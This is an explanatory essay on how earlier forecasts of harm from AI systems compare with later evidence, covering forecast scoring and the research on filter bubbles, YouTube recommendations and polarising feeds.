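# How predicted harms from earlier AI systems compare with later evidence

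## What counts as a forecast of harm and how to score one

Since about 2011, writers, researchers and AI companies have publicly predicted that particular kinds of AI software would damage society. The first well-known predictions concerned recommender systems, which select and order what a person sees in a social media feed or a list of suggested videos. Critics expected these systems to show people mostly opinions they already held and to push some of them towards extremism. Later warnings concerned deepfakes (images, audio or video that AI has made or altered to depict something that did not happen) and programs that write fluent text. Many of these predictions are now old enough to compare with evidence. In 2026, AI companies are making similar claims about frontier models, the most capable general AI models of the day, and using those claims to decide what to release.

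A harm forecast is a public claim that a technology will cause a stated kind of damage. A forecast is easiest to check when it specifies an event, a date and a probability. Most famous claims about AI had neither a date nor a probability. In *Is That Real?*, written for the University of Virginia's news site, McKenzie (2023) reported that political experts at the university feared last-minute deepfake attack ads that might "turn the tide of an election". The warning gives no probability and doesn't specify which election or year.

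Five years earlier, in June 2018, Rebecca Crootof, a law researcher at Yale, bet that a deepfake would disrupt an electoral campaign somewhere in the world before the end of the year. The terms, which Political Wire's *Will Deepfakes Disrupt the Midterm Elections* (2018) quoted from the magazine Wired, required the video to get more than 2 million views before anyone debunked it. Her claim can be checked because it specifies an event and a date, but it gives no probability. The prize was a cocktail, and a person might take such a bet whether they thought the chance of winning was 30% or 80%.

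A question on a play-money prediction market, *Will there be a major deepfake scandal*, had all three parts. It concerned the 2024 US presidential campaign. A deepfake counted only if its maker apparently meant to influence the election, if it reached at least 100,000 voters, and if many people went on believing it after a conclusive debunking. At one point traders put the chance at 26%. A commenter noted that the fake Joe Biden robocalls before the New Hampshire primary had reached an estimated 25,000 voters at most, well short of the threshold. Without the threshold, believers and sceptics could both have claimed that episode for their side. (Even so, "many people" leaves room for a quarrel.)

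Verbal phrases are a poor substitute for a numerical probability because each can cover a wide range. Tetlock (2016), in *How Much Better Can We Get*, listed the ranges for common phrases: "could happen" spans 2% to 56%, and "a real possibility" 22% to 89%. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who runs forecasting tournaments, argued in *Edge Master Class 2015* that pundits stay vague deliberately, because they know that the world will surprise them and want to keep their credibility. The problem is not specific to AI, since Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for the track record of forecasts made ten or more years ahead and found that forecasters had often worded them too loosely to judge.

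### Four links between a technology and a harm

For a predicted harm to occur, the technology must have the capability, someone must use it harmfully, the result must reach people, and it must change an outcome, such as how they vote or how much money they have. A forecast can be right about the first three conditions and wrong about the last.

In an invented example, a security researcher warns in January that somebody will clone the voice of the challenger in the town's May mayoral election, tell her supporters that polling day has moved, and so make her lose. By April the cloning software is good enough. In the final week a prankster dials 6,000 households at random and plays them the fake message, and most of them listen to the end. The challenger loses by 2,900 votes. According to the electoral roll, however, turnout was 41% both in the households that got the call and in those that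 did not, so she would have lost anyway. The researcher was right about the capability, the harmful use and the reach, but wrong that the message would change the outcome. A forecast of harm is always partly a claim about the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the technology.

Evidence tends to become scarcer further along the chain. A laboratory can demonstrate a capability in an afternoon, but researchers need a comparison group to show a changed outcome, and real elections seldom provide one as neatly as the prankster did. Forecasters also stop at different points along the chain. Crootof's bet depended mostly on reach, and the 26% question also covered belief, but neither required any votes to change.

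### Verdicts

Since most of the forecasts lack a probability, a verdict in words has to do most of the work.

| Verdict | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Supported | The harm occurred much as the forecaster described it, with evidence for every link the claim relied on |
| Partly supported | Some links held and others failed, or the harm was real but much smaller than forecast |
| Early | The harm arrived in the form described, but after the date the forecaster gave or implied |
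| Not supported | The date passed without the harm, or research capable of detecting it did not find it |
| Not yet testable | The date lies ahead, the wording fits any outcome, or nobody has gathered the data |

A forecast counts as "early" only once the harm has appeared, because otherwise any failed forecast could be called early. Until then, a forecast whose date has passed is not supported. An article in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures and harms, revisited the deepfake panic of 2018 during the generative AI boom of 2022. Sam Gregory, who studies deepfakes at the human-rights group Witness, said that reality was "nowhere near" the disaster scenarios of 2018, one of which had North Korea's leader declaring nuclear war. The article's writer allowed that the predictions "may have just been early". That may be right, but nobody could know it at that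 point.

Some forecasts are worded so that they can't be proven wrong. FindLaw's *Year 2000 Report* quotes US senator Robert Bennett, who said in June 1998 that he did not know whether the coming date change in computers would be a "bump in the road" or set off a major worldwide recession. His statement was honest, but no outcome between those two could have contradicted it.

### Calibration and the Brier score

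When forecasters do give probabilities, we should check their calibration, meaning how closely those probabilities match how often the events occur. For example, a meteorologist who says "70 percent chance of rain" is well calibrated if it rains on 7 out of 10 such days (Long Now Foundation, 2015).

The usual score also comes from meteorology. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed to penalise a forecaster by the squared distance between the forecast and the result. For a yes-or-no event the score is

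(p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Someone who gave 90% to a harm that does not occur scores 0.9² = 0.81, and someone who gave it 20% scores 0.04. If the harm does occur, the first forecaster scores 0.01 and the second 0.64. Saying 50% every time earns 0.25 whatever happens. (Brier's own version adds the same penalty again for the "no" side, so it runs from 0 to 2 and comes out at exactly double these figures.)

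Squaring the distance has a useful consequence, which is that bluffing does not pay. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance is q but announces p. The score to expect is then

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

and this is smallest when p equals q. A person who believes 70% and says so expects 0.21. The same person, announcing certainty to sound more impressive, expects 0.30. Brier warned that forecasters who put down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them would fool nobody but themselves. His data included a case of overconfidence: in a series of 85 rain forecasts, rain followed only about half of those that gave it a chance of 80% or more.

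One outcome cannot prove a forecaster wrong unless the forecast was 0% or 100%. If somebody says a harm is 90% likely and it doesn't happen, that result had a 1 in 10 chance even if 90% was exactly right. Two such misses on unrelated questions would have a 1 in 100 chance, and three a 1 in 1,000 chance, so it takes a series of forecasts to expose a bad forecaster. The questions must be independent, so forty pundits who warned about deepfakes in the same election provide closer to one test than forty. How much a track record should change anyone's view of a new warning depends on how often such harms occur in general.

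Vague language also makes a forecast hard to score. If a harm described as "a real possibility" doesn't happen, the forecast scores 0.05 (good) if the phrase meant 22% and 0.79 (terrible) if it meant 89%.

### Measuring a change in attitudes

Several of the harms that critics forecast for social media are changes in how people feel, which researchers measure with surveys. The most important for the feed experiments is affective polarization, which is dislike of the opposing party relative to one's own. *What Do We Measure When We Measure Affective Partisanship?* (Druckman and Levendusky, 2018) describes the most common measure, the feeling thermometer, on which people rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Some researchers use only the rating of the opposing party, and others subtract it from the rating of one's own. *Americans’ views of the opposite party have declined even further*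 (Good Authority, 2025) reports that the average rating of the opposing party fell from 48 degrees in 1978 to 31 in 2016 and 26 in 2024 in the interviews of the American National Election Study, a long-running survey.

Those numbers probably overstate how much neighbours hate each other. Druckman and Levendusky randomly assigned people to rate the other party's voters, its politicians or simply "the party". Voters got 28.8 degrees, politicians 24.7 and the party 23.4, which suggests that people think mainly of politicians when they hear a party's name. About 80% of the same sample were comfortable having friends or neighbours from the other party.

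Whether a change of two degrees is large depends on how much people's answers differ. The standard deviation measures this spread and is roughly the typical distance between one person's answer and the average. The margins of error in Druckman and Levendusky's survey imply a standard deviation of about 23 degrees for ratings of the other side. A shift of two degrees is therefore about 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the middle of a line of 100 people, ordered by their ratings, to about 54th place. Researchers report effects in standard deviations so that they can compare results from a thermometer with results from, for example, a five-point trust scale.

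Every such estimate has a margin of error. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), people whose feeds showed them less partisan hostility warmed to the other party by 2.11 degrees, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.15 to 4.06. The method for calculating such an interval captures the true value in about 95 of every 100 studies. Loosely speaking, the interval contains the effects that fit the data reasonably well, which here range from almost zero to about four degrees.

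An interval that includes zero does not prove that nothing happened. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a trial in which doctors compared two treatments for internal bleeding in 100 patients, although a calculation had suggested that they needed 1,800. The trial's power, meaning its chance of detecting the difference that the doctors considered worthwhile, was 5%. The doctors found no significant difference and concluded that the treatments were equally effective, even though their confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points. A real benefit can go unrecognized for years when studies are small. Of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after heart attacks, only five gave a significant result, yet the pooled data showed 22% fewer deaths.

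The same arithmetic applies to feeds. With a standard deviation of 23 degrees, a simple comparison needs about 2,100 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-degree effect. With 200 in each group, the chance drops to about one in seven, and an estimated effect of exactly zero would still be compatible with a shift of four degrees either way. A null result counts against a forecast only if the confidence interval is narrow enough to exclude the harm the forecaster had in mind.

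### Harms that people may have averted

Some warnings look false because people acted on them, which is the prevention problem. Marginal Revolution's *The Prophet's Paradox* (2025) describes a critic who cited the 1980s warnings about ozone loss and skin cancer as exaggerated predictions of a disaster that never came. But governments had since agreed to phase out the chemicals responsible.

The year 2000 computer bug, or Y2K, is much harder to judge. Programmers had long saved memory by storing years as two digits, so software might read 00 as 1900. In the late 1990s, experts warned of widespread failures. The United States spent about $100 billion on preparations, and January 2000 brought mostly minor faults.

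On one reading, the Y2K repairs worked. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem judged the threat real and the money necessary in *Y2K Aftermath* (2000). Martyn Thomas, who had led Y2K services at the consultancy Deloitte, described in *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (2017) what engineers found when they set clocks forward. At a Swedish nuclear plant, the computers could not recognise the date and shut down the reactor. At a Chrysler factory, the security system let nobody in or out. Thomas was defending his own work, but the tests had definite results.

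The economist John Quiggin argued in *The Y2K scare* (2005) that most of the money spent preparing for Y2K was wasted. He had been a public sceptic before the event, so he had his own record to defend. His best evidence is a rough comparison with those who prepared late or very little. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and many small firms and schools elsewhere did almost nothing, yet they had few problems. He concluded that most organisations could have waited and fixed whatever broke.

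Italy is a weaker comparison than it first appears, because it spent an estimated $2.5 billion in 1999, or $97 per telephone line by Thomas's figures, compared with $195 in the United States. Latecomers could also use cheap repair tools that others had paid to develop. The evidence from small firms and schools is harder to dismiss. The senators' figures also support Quiggin on one point. Experts had projected that 2–3% of the chips built into lifts, power stations and other equipment would fail, but testing in late 1999 lowered the estimate to 0.001%. Repairs do not obviously explain so large a drop. Most likely, engineers prevented some serious failures in critical software and the forecasts of general collapse were wrong. But nobody evaluated this properly at the time, and 25 years later Quiggin observed in his retrospective *Y2K* that hardly anyone had changed their mind.

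Quiggin also pointed out that advocates of full repair ran little risk, since they could credit the repairs if nothing went wrong. An AI company that holds back a model and then sees no disaster is in the same position. Crediting the precaution requires evidence of what it prevented, or a comparison with places where nobody took it.

### Harms that nobody counts

The senators thought the full extent of Y2K problems might never be known, because companies and countries had no incentive to report them. Thirty-two countries reported no incidents to the international body keeping track, though reliable news services were reporting incidents in many of those countries.

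One of the worst failures stayed hidden because no alarm went off and each wrong result looked like an ordinary one. In January 2000, software in nine British hospitals began to miscalculate women's dates of birth, and more than 150 pregnant women received wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome. According to Thomas, the error was discovered only when a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusual number of babies born with the condition. A low count of incidents is evidence against a forecast only if someone could have noticed the harm and had a reason to report it. Otherwise the forecast is not yet testable.

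## Filter bubbles and radicalising recommendations: what people are shown, 2011 to 2025

In May 2011 the American activist Eli Pariser published *The Filter Bubble*, a book about how websites had begun to tailor what each visitor saw. He got the idea from a Google blog post announcing personalised search for everyone. In an interview with The Marginalian on publication day (*The Filter Bubble*, 2011), he defined a filter bubble as the "personal universe of information" that the filters of Google, Facebook and other sites create for each person from what that person is most likely to click on.

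In *Cause for Concern*, an extract from the book, Pariser listed three ways in which personalised filtering differed from choosing a partisan newspaper or cable channel. Each person is alone in their bubble, with no fellow viewers to share a frame of reference. They cannot see the filter or the assumptions about them built into it, and they never chose to enter the bubble. He called the bubble a "centrifugal force, pulling us apart", and expected personalised filters to become increasingly hard to avoid because they were profitable.

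He gave no date, and no figure for how narrow a bubble would have to be. The forecast comes to two claims: that personalised search and feeds would enclose people in what they already believed, and that a society of such people would lose the common ground a democracy needs. (He also feared that software chasing clicks would bury important news under gossip.)

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein had raised a similar worry ten years earlier. His book *Republic.com* (2001) warned of "echo chambers", in which people use the abundance of choice online to hear only from those who agree with them. In Sunstein's account people build the chamber themselves, whereas in Pariser's it is built for them without their noticing. A reviewer for the magazine Reason objected that Sunstein had to show that the average user was more cocooned than before, not just that some people were in cocoons. Testing Pariser's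 forecast requires the same comparison over time.

### From clicks to a narrower feed

Pariser described a feedback loop. A site records what a person and similar people click on, uses those records to predict what the person will click on next, and puts the likeliest items at the top. People mostly choose from items near the top, so their next clicks come from a selection already weighted towards their interests, and the site uses those clicks for its next prediction.

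A small preference can grow large in such a loop. Take an invented reader who clicks on 20% of the articles she agrees with and 15% of those she disagrees with. Her feed starts with equal numbers of each, and every day the software divides the space in proportion to the previous day's clicks. The ratio of agreeable to disagreeable articles then grows by 20/15, or 4/3, each day:

ratio after n days = (4/3)ⁿ

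In this example, articles the user likes make up 57% of her feed after one day, 81% after five and 95% after ten, even though her taste has not changed. The example leaves out things that slow this narrowing in a real feed. For instance, her friends keep posting things she dislikes, and the software may rank a post higher because she is close to the person who wrote it.

Pariser thought he had seen the loop in his own Facebook feed. He told WNYC Studios' *The Filter Bubble* that he had deliberately befriended conservatives, then noticed that he hadn't seen their posts for a long time. He clicked more often on links from progressives. In his best-known example, two people he knew searched for "BP" during the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, and one got information about the spill while the other got investment tips. These were good reasons to investigate, but two searches and one person's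 feed cannot show how common or how large the effect is.

### Tests on Facebook, news sites and Google

*Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook*, published in Science in 2015 by the Facebook researchers Bakshy, Messing and Adamic, was the first large test. They followed 10.1 million American users who had stated their politics on their profiles, and tracked 226,000 links to serious news and opinion for six months from July 2014. They scored each link by the politics of the people who shared it, to measure how much material from the opposing political side remained at each stage between publication and click.

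| Stage | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Share of opposing articles if people saw a random selection | 45% | 40% |
| Share of opposing articles among those friends posted | 24% | 35% |
| How much less likely the ranking was to show an opposing article than an agreeable one | 8% | 5% |
| How much less likely the user was to click on an opposing article than an agreeable one | 6% | 17% |

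On these figures, liberals' choice of friends lowered the share of opposing articles they saw from 45% to 24%. The ranking added a small filter-bubble effect, lowering the share further to between 22% and 23%.

Pariser replied within days, in an essay that Gizmodo republished. He conceded that the effect was smaller than he would have guessed but denied that it was negligible. He also pointed out that the study's main conclusion, that individual choice limits exposure more than the algorithm does, held for conservatives but not for liberals, for whom the ranking removed slightly more than their own clicking did. He added, fairly, that choice and ranking are hard to separate when the ranking responds to past choices, that only 9% of users had declared their politics, and that no outsider could repeat the study without Facebook's permission.

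Pariser had weaker evidence for his other concern, that important news was being buried. He wrote that only 7% of what people clicked on was serious news, but Bakshy and colleagues had reported that people clicked on 7% of the serious news in their feeds.

*Filter Bubbles, Echo Chambers, and Online News Consumption* (Flaxman, Goel and Rao, 2016) provided better evidence on that point by following people across the whole web. It used three months of browsing records from 2013, covering 1.2 million Americans who had installed a Microsoft toolbar, and focused on 50,000 regular news readers. Only about 1 in 300 clicks on Facebook links led to a substantive news article, and most went to photos and videos.

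To measure segregation, they gave each news outlet a score equal to the estimated share of its readers who had voted Republican. Among the twenty most popular outlets it ran from 0.30 for the BBC to 0.61 for the conservative site Newsmax. Each reader's position, μ, is the average score of the outlets they read, and segregation is the typical distance between two readers picked at random:

segregation = √E(μᵢ − μⱼ)² = √2 · σ

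where σ is the standard deviation of readers' positions. Overall it was 0.11, which is the distance between ABC News and Fox News. It varied with how people reached an article.

| Route to the article | News reports | Opinion pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Google News | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Going directly to an outlet's site | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Social media | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Search engine | 0.12 | 0.20 |

Readers were further apart politically when they came through search or social media, which fits Pariser's forecast, but Google News, which personalised its results, had the lowest segregation of all. The same people also read more from the opposing side when they came through search or social media than when they went straight to an outlet. Both can be true because the average slant of what different people read can move further apart while each person's reading becomes more varied. Someone who goes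 straight to a newspaper's site sees only that newspaper. Direct visits accounted for 79% of the news reports these readers read, and 78% of the readers got most of their news from a single publication.

In *Popping the Filter Bubble*, a blog post on the early results, Goel (2013) calculated that opinion pieces reached through search and social media made up only 2% of news reading. He wrote that the ingredients for fragmentation were in place but that the harm had so far been "largely avoided". The records came from desktop computers in 2013, so they don't show whether this remained true in later years or applied to phones.

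*Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (Robertson, Green and colleagues, 2022; published in Nature in 2023) later tested search, the source of the BP story, more directly. Volunteers installed a browser extension that saved the Google results shown to them, capturing about 105,000 result pages from 276 people in late 2018 and 228,000 from 459 people in 2020. The researchers could compare what Google displayed, what people clicked on, and which news sites they visited by any route. They scored each site from −1 (only Democrats share it on Twitter) to +1 (only Republicans do).

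In 2018 the gap between the average strong Republican and the average strong Democrat was 0.062 in the results Google displayed, 0.106 in the results they clicked on and 0.206 in all their news browsing. In 2020 the gaps were 0.037, 0.096 and 0.134. A gap of 0.134 is about the distance between Fox News and the further-right Breitbart, while 0.037 is closer to the distance between the Washington Post and the New York Times. People's search words and demographic characteristics explained most of the small gap in displayed results. Two people who search for "obamacare" and "health care reform" will get different pages even if the search engine has no information about either of them.

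The pattern for unreliable news sites was similar. In 2018 they appeared on 2% of result pages and made up 3% of the news people visited, and about 12% of participants made 90% of the visits to these sites. The volunteers were few, and people willing to install tracking software may be unusual. But a filter strong enough to isolate people should have produced a large gap in the first of the three measurements, and that gap was the smallest of the three.

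These studies share a weakness. Flaxman and colleagues and Robertson and colleagues gave each news site a single score, so a liberal opinion piece on a generally conservative site counted as conservative. Solomon Messing, one of the three Facebook researchers of 2015, argued in *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'*, a commentary on his own site, that scoring individual links is much better because site-wide scores make highly partisan material look moderate, especially on sites such as YouTube and Reddit. He still saw no meaningful filter bubble in Facebook's data from 2020, partly because in one experiment the ranked feed contained less political material from like-minded sources than a chronological one.

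Pariser had considered the bubble worse than partisan television, which viewers at least choose knowingly. Muise, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying partisan news diets in Web and TV audiences*, measured both, using panels of tens of thousands of Americans from 2016 to 2019. They counted people as segregated if at least half of their news time in a month went to sources on one side. About 17% of Americans met that standard through television and about 4% online. Only 21% of people with a left-leaning online diet in one month still had it the next, and 29% of those with a right-leaning one. The online panel covered only desktop and laptop browsers, so it missed what people read in phone apps. Even so, this comparison with older media, which Reason's reviewer had asked for, does not support Pariser's forecast.

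### The claim about YouTube

By 2018 critics feared that recommendation software would lead people to more extreme material, as well as giving them more of the same. In *YouTube, the Great Radicalizer*, an opinion article for the New York Times, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci (2018) wrote that after she watched videos of Donald Trump's rallies during the 2016 campaign, YouTube began to suggest white supremacist rants and Holocaust denial. She then opened a new account and watched videos of Hillary Clinton and Bernie Sanders, and the suggestions moved towards left-wing conspiracy theories. She reported a similar pattern outside politics, where videos about jogging led to videos about ultramarathons.

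She argued that Google, which owns YouTube, earns more from advertising the longer people watch, and that its software apparently recommended more extreme material because that kept them watching. She concluded that YouTube "may be one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century".

Morris (2018), in *How YouTube Pushes Viewers Towards Extremism*, reported on Tufekci's article for Fortune the next day and called her exercise informal and unscientific. But Tufekci had other evidence. Guillaume Chaslot, a former YouTube engineer, had helped the Wall Street Journal show that the site often suggested far-right or far-left videos to people who watched fairly mainstream news. Jonathan Albright, a researcher at Columbia University, had searched for "crisis actor" (a conspiracy theorists' term for survivors of school shootings) and followed the suggestions into a network of some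 9,000 conspiracy videos. By YouTube's own figure, quoted in *Deradicalizing YouTube* (2022), recommendations accounted for more than 70% of all viewing time on the site.

In September 2018 the research institute Data & Society published a related warning. According to CJR's *YouTube’s secret life as an engine for right-wing radicalization* (2018), the report placed more of the blame on video makers who deliberately draw viewers in. A viewer could be drawn in by following a guest from one host's channel to another, without any recommendation from an algorithm. Tufekci's claim holds only if the suggestions become more extreme than what the viewer has been watching, ordinary viewers follow them, and their views change as a result.

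### What the audits found

The first large audit seemed to confirm her fears. For *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (2019, final version 2020), Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues collected 72 million comments on 330,925 videos. They sorted political channels into three groups. The mildest, the "Intellectual Dark Web", consisted of podcasters and academics who enjoy controversy. The "alt-lite" flirted with white nationalist ideas while disowning them, and the "alt-right" openly supported them.

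The researchers then tracked commenters from one year to the next. In 2017, 1.25 million people commented only on videos from the two milder groups. Of those the researchers could still trace, about 12% commented on alt-right videos in 2018, most of them only once or twice. Among people who had commented only on mainstream media channels, roughly 5% did. About 40% of the people who commented on alt-right videos in 2018 had earlier commented only on the milder groups.

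This is decent evidence that an audience moved towards the alt-right. Comments are an imperfect sign of agreement, but the researchers checked 900 of them and found only five that criticised the video. A more serious limitation is that the study began with people who had no alt-right comments, so the number of alt-right commenters among them could only stay at zero or rise, and it did not count people who moved away from the alt-right.

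The study by Horta Ribeiro and colleagues is also weak evidence that recommendations caused the movement. The researchers collected more than 2 million recommendations between May and July 2019 and simulated a viewer who clicks through five of them at random. Starting from an alt-lite channel and following suggested channels, this viewer came across an alt-right channel about 1 time in 25. When the viewer followed suggested videos instead, which is closer to how most people use the site, the rate was about 1 in 2,000. The researchers did not claim that recommendations caused the movement, and they warned that their simulation lacked personalisation and that the software might have behaved differently in the past. Another 2019 audit, by Ledwich and Zaitsev, found that the recommendations favoured mainstream media over fringe channels, according to the literature survey in *Examining the Role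 of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics on the Formation* (2026).

Haroon and colleagues (2022), in *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?*, tested personalised recommendations using about 100,000 "sock puppets", automated accounts that first watched videos of one political leaning so that YouTube would treat them as users with that taste. The recommendations matched each account's leaning, and the match grew stronger as the account followed more of them, especially on the right. In the version published in PNAS in 2023, extremist, conspiratorial and otherwise problematic channels also became more common as accounts followed more recommendations. These channels never made up more than 2.5% of recommendations, but over a third of the accounts were shown at least one.

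That supports Tufekci on the direction of the recommendations, but less clearly on the size of the effect. A viewer who gets one such suggestion in forty still has thirty-nine others to click on, and a test with an automated account cannot show which of them a person would choose.

### What real viewers did

Two studies looked at people's own browsing. Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2021), in *Examining the Consumption of Radical Content on YouTube*, used records from a representative panel of more than 300,000 Americans between January 2016 and December 2019. News viewing on YouTube was mostly mainstream. The audience for far-right channels was small and stable as a share of news viewers, and its members tended to read similar material elsewhere on the web. The researchers found no evidence that recommendations systematically caused people to watch far-right videos. As *Deradicalizing YouTube*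 summarises the result, most viewers of such videos arrived from search results, the home page or another website, and not along a chain of suggestions. (The home page is a weak point here, since YouTube personalises that too.)

Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Subscriptions and External Links Help Drive Resentful Users to Alternative and Extremist YouTube Channels*, combined browsing data from 1,181 Americans in 2020 with surveys of their attitudes. Most views of extremist channels came from a small group of people who already scored high on racial and gender resentment, many of whom subscribed to the channels. People who did not subscribe rarely saw a recommendation for one and rarely followed it. In an earlier report from the same project, covering 915 people, 9.2% had watched at least one video from an extremist channel, but such videos made up less than 1% of the recommendations people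 followed. Both figures appear in *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?*.

Automated accounts drift towards the extremes, but most real viewers don't. A sock puppet follows recommendations for as long as the researcher programs it to, whereas a person may search for something else or close the window. Sock puppets are therefore useful for measuring what YouTube offers, but not what people watch. Viewing logs record what people watch, but they can't separate the effect of a recommendation from the viewer's own interest, as Haroon and colleagues pointed out. A subscriber to an extremist channel who clicks on a suggested video from that channel might have searched for the channel anyway.

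A third design was meant to separate the recommender's effect from the user's own choices. In *Causally Estimating the Effect of YouTube's Recommender System Using Counterfactual Bots* (2024), Hosseinmardi and colleagues had automated accounts replay the viewing histories of real people. One account then kept watching what the real person had watched next, while others with the same history picked from YouTube's suggestions by a fixed rule. Any difference between the first account and the others shows what the person's own choices added.

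On average, the accounts that relied on recommendations watched less partisan content than the real people did, and the difference was largest for the heaviest consumers of partisan videos. The researchers also switched partisan accounts to moderate videos. Within about 30 videos, the suggestions beside the player no longer reflected their earlier partisan viewing, though the home page took longer to change. This suggests that people who want fewer partisan recommendations can get them by watching moderate videos.

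### YouTube's changes in 2019

Most of this evidence is limited because researchers collected it after YouTube had changed the system. In January 2019, less than a year after Tufekci's article, the company announced that it would recommend fewer "borderline" videos, meaning those that come close to breaking its rules, and fewer videos containing harmful misinformation. In December it reported that the time Americans spent watching such videos through recommendations from channels they did not subscribe to had fallen by 70%.

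Every audit described above collected its recommendations after the first announcement, as did Chen and colleagues, and the counterfactual bots also tested the later software. None of these studies can show what a viewer would have been recommended in 2016. The prevention problem therefore applies here too. If the recommender was harmless in 2022, the warnings made in 2018 may have been wrong, or they may have led to changes that prevented the harm.

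YouTube's own figure gives some support to the second reading, because a 70% cut implies that there was a fair amount to cut. But "borderline" was YouTube's own category, which included miracle cures and flat-earth videos as well as political extremism, and outsiders could not check the count. The panel of 300,000 is the best evidence on the earlier period, because three of its four years came before the change. The data from those years do not show recommendations moving ordinary viewers to the far right in large numbers.

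Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether watching the suggested videos changes people's opinions, which none of these studies had done, in *Short-term Exposure to Filter-bubble Recommendation Systems Has Limited Polarization Effects*, also published in PNAS. They built a website that looked like YouTube, filled it with real YouTube videos and controlled the suggestions. Across four experiments, nearly 9,000 people received either balanced suggestions or ones slanted to imitate filter bubbles and rabbit holes. The videos covered policy questions such as gun control and the minimum wage. Even heavy slanting had little effect on people's opinions.

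The experiments were short, and results from a few videos about the minimum wage may not apply to someone who watches white nationalist videos for a year. Radicalisation could also do great harm while affecting too few people for the experiments to detect. Suppose that recommendations moved 1 viewer in 1,000 by 50 points on a 100-point scale and had no effect on anyone else. The average would shift by only 0.05 points, which no experiment on 9,000 people could detect, yet among a billion users there would be a million such viewers. Viewing logs are better suited to this question, since a panel of 300,000 would contain about 300 of them, but it would still be hard to tell those 300 apart from people who were looking for the material anyway.

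### Why reviewers of the same research disagree

Credible studies have reached opposite conclusions about whether filter bubbles exist. *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research* (Hartmann, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined 129 peer-reviewed studies published up to the end of 2023 to find out why. The results depended heavily on what the researchers had measured. Studies of homophily, the tendency to connect with similar people, often found echo chambers, as did computational analyses of social media data. Studies of the content people encountered, and surveys covering all the media they used, tended not to.

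Studies of reposts and studies of exposure can both be right about the same person. Someone who reposts only Green politicians appears isolated in a map of who reposts whom, but she may scroll past conservative posts every day and watch the evening news with her father. The map records only whom she endorses. Pariser's forecast was about what people see, which exposure studies measure, so those studies deserve more weight in judging it.

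The review is limited because most of the studies it covered concerned the United States, which has a two-party system, and few dealt with short-video or messaging apps. Hartmann and colleagues also treated "echo chamber" and "filter bubble" as one concept. They left terms such as "recommendation algorithms" and "selective exposure" out of their search because including them returned more than 10,000 results, so the review may be missing some of the most relevant work.

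In *Filter bubble* (2019), the media scholar Axel Bruns went further and wanted to abandon the term. He complained that Pariser had never defined it clearly, so each researcher had to invent a definition and nobody could compare the results. He cited three studies from 2018 in which people with different politics got largely overlapping results from Google in the United States and Germany. On social media, he argued, people with many interests come across politics by accident, and these people use more news sources than people who stay off social media. Even extremists are not cut off, since readers of white supremacist sites were more likely than ordinary news readers to visit the New York Times. He thought the real filtering happened in people's minds, and that talk of bubbles let politicians and journalists blame technology for their own loss of support.

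His evidence on search has held up well. His case against the concept as a whole is less convincing because his working definition is so strict. Under it, a filter bubble forms when members of a group choose to communicate with each other "to the exclusion of outsiders". This leaves out algorithms, which were the point of Pariser's argument, and almost nobody is that isolated. It would also rule out the 5% and 8% effects that Facebook's own researchers measured, which are small but of the kind Pariser described.

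In The Markup's *Popping the Filter Bubble* (2021), an interview ten years after his book, Pariser said he had thought too much about content and too little about relationships. He thought few people see one Islamic State video and leave to fight, but people do fall into communities, and recommendations influence which ones. He had also come to think it naive to expect that showing liberals more Fox News articles would make them more sympathetic to conservatives, since the articles that reach them are often the most inflammatory and confirm their low opinion of conservatives. Asked whether the filter bubble was worse than he had expected, he said it was "about as bad as I thought".

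The first two points are sensible, but they make the last one hard to accept. If exposure to opposing views does little good, then a lack of it does less harm than the book claimed. The claim about communities is also a new forecast, which studies of news links cannot test.

### Verdicts on the two forecasts

Pariser's 2011 forecast is partly supported. He was right that personalisation would spread and that it would tilt what people see towards their own side. But the tilt on Facebook was a few percentage points at most, researchers could barely find one in Google's results, and nobody has shown that personalisation isolated more than a small minority. Americans were about four times as likely to have a one-sided news diet from television as online. Pariser also claimed that personalised feeds divide society. Testing that claim requires evidence about attitudes, which researchers later gathered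 by changing people's feeds at random.

The evidence does not support the best-known form of Tufekci's 2018 claim, that YouTube's recommendations turn ordinary viewers into extremists on a large scale. The recommendations did sometimes lead to extreme videos, probably more often before 2019 than after. But few people watched those videos, and most who did seem to have been looking for them already. Tufekci may have been right about a small number of susceptible viewers in 2016 or 2017, but that narrower claim can't be tested yet because only YouTube could reconstruct what its software recommended to them.

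## Experiments on Facebook and Instagram: do feeds polarise? 2018 to 2024

After Donald Trump won the US presidential election in November 2016, critics began to make a stronger version of Pariser's claim that personalised feeds divide society. That month New York magazine ran an article headed "Donald Trump Won Because of Facebook". In October 2018 Jack Dorsey, Twitter's chief executive, said Twitter "does contribute to filter bubbles". Eight days before the 2020 election, a Washington Post opinion article called Facebook an echo chamber, under a headline that ended "Blame its algorithm". Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, testified to a US Senate subcommittee in October 2021 that the company's products "stoke division". She criticised ranking posts by engagement and recommended ordering feeds by time instead.

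Ranking by engagement adds likes, comments and shares to the click-based feedback loop that Pariser described. Angry posts about political opponents tend to attract reactions, so the critics expected ranked feeds to contain more of these posts. They also expected people who read such posts every day to dislike the other party more. If the critics were right, people should become less hostile when they leave the platform or when their feed is no longer ranked by engagement.

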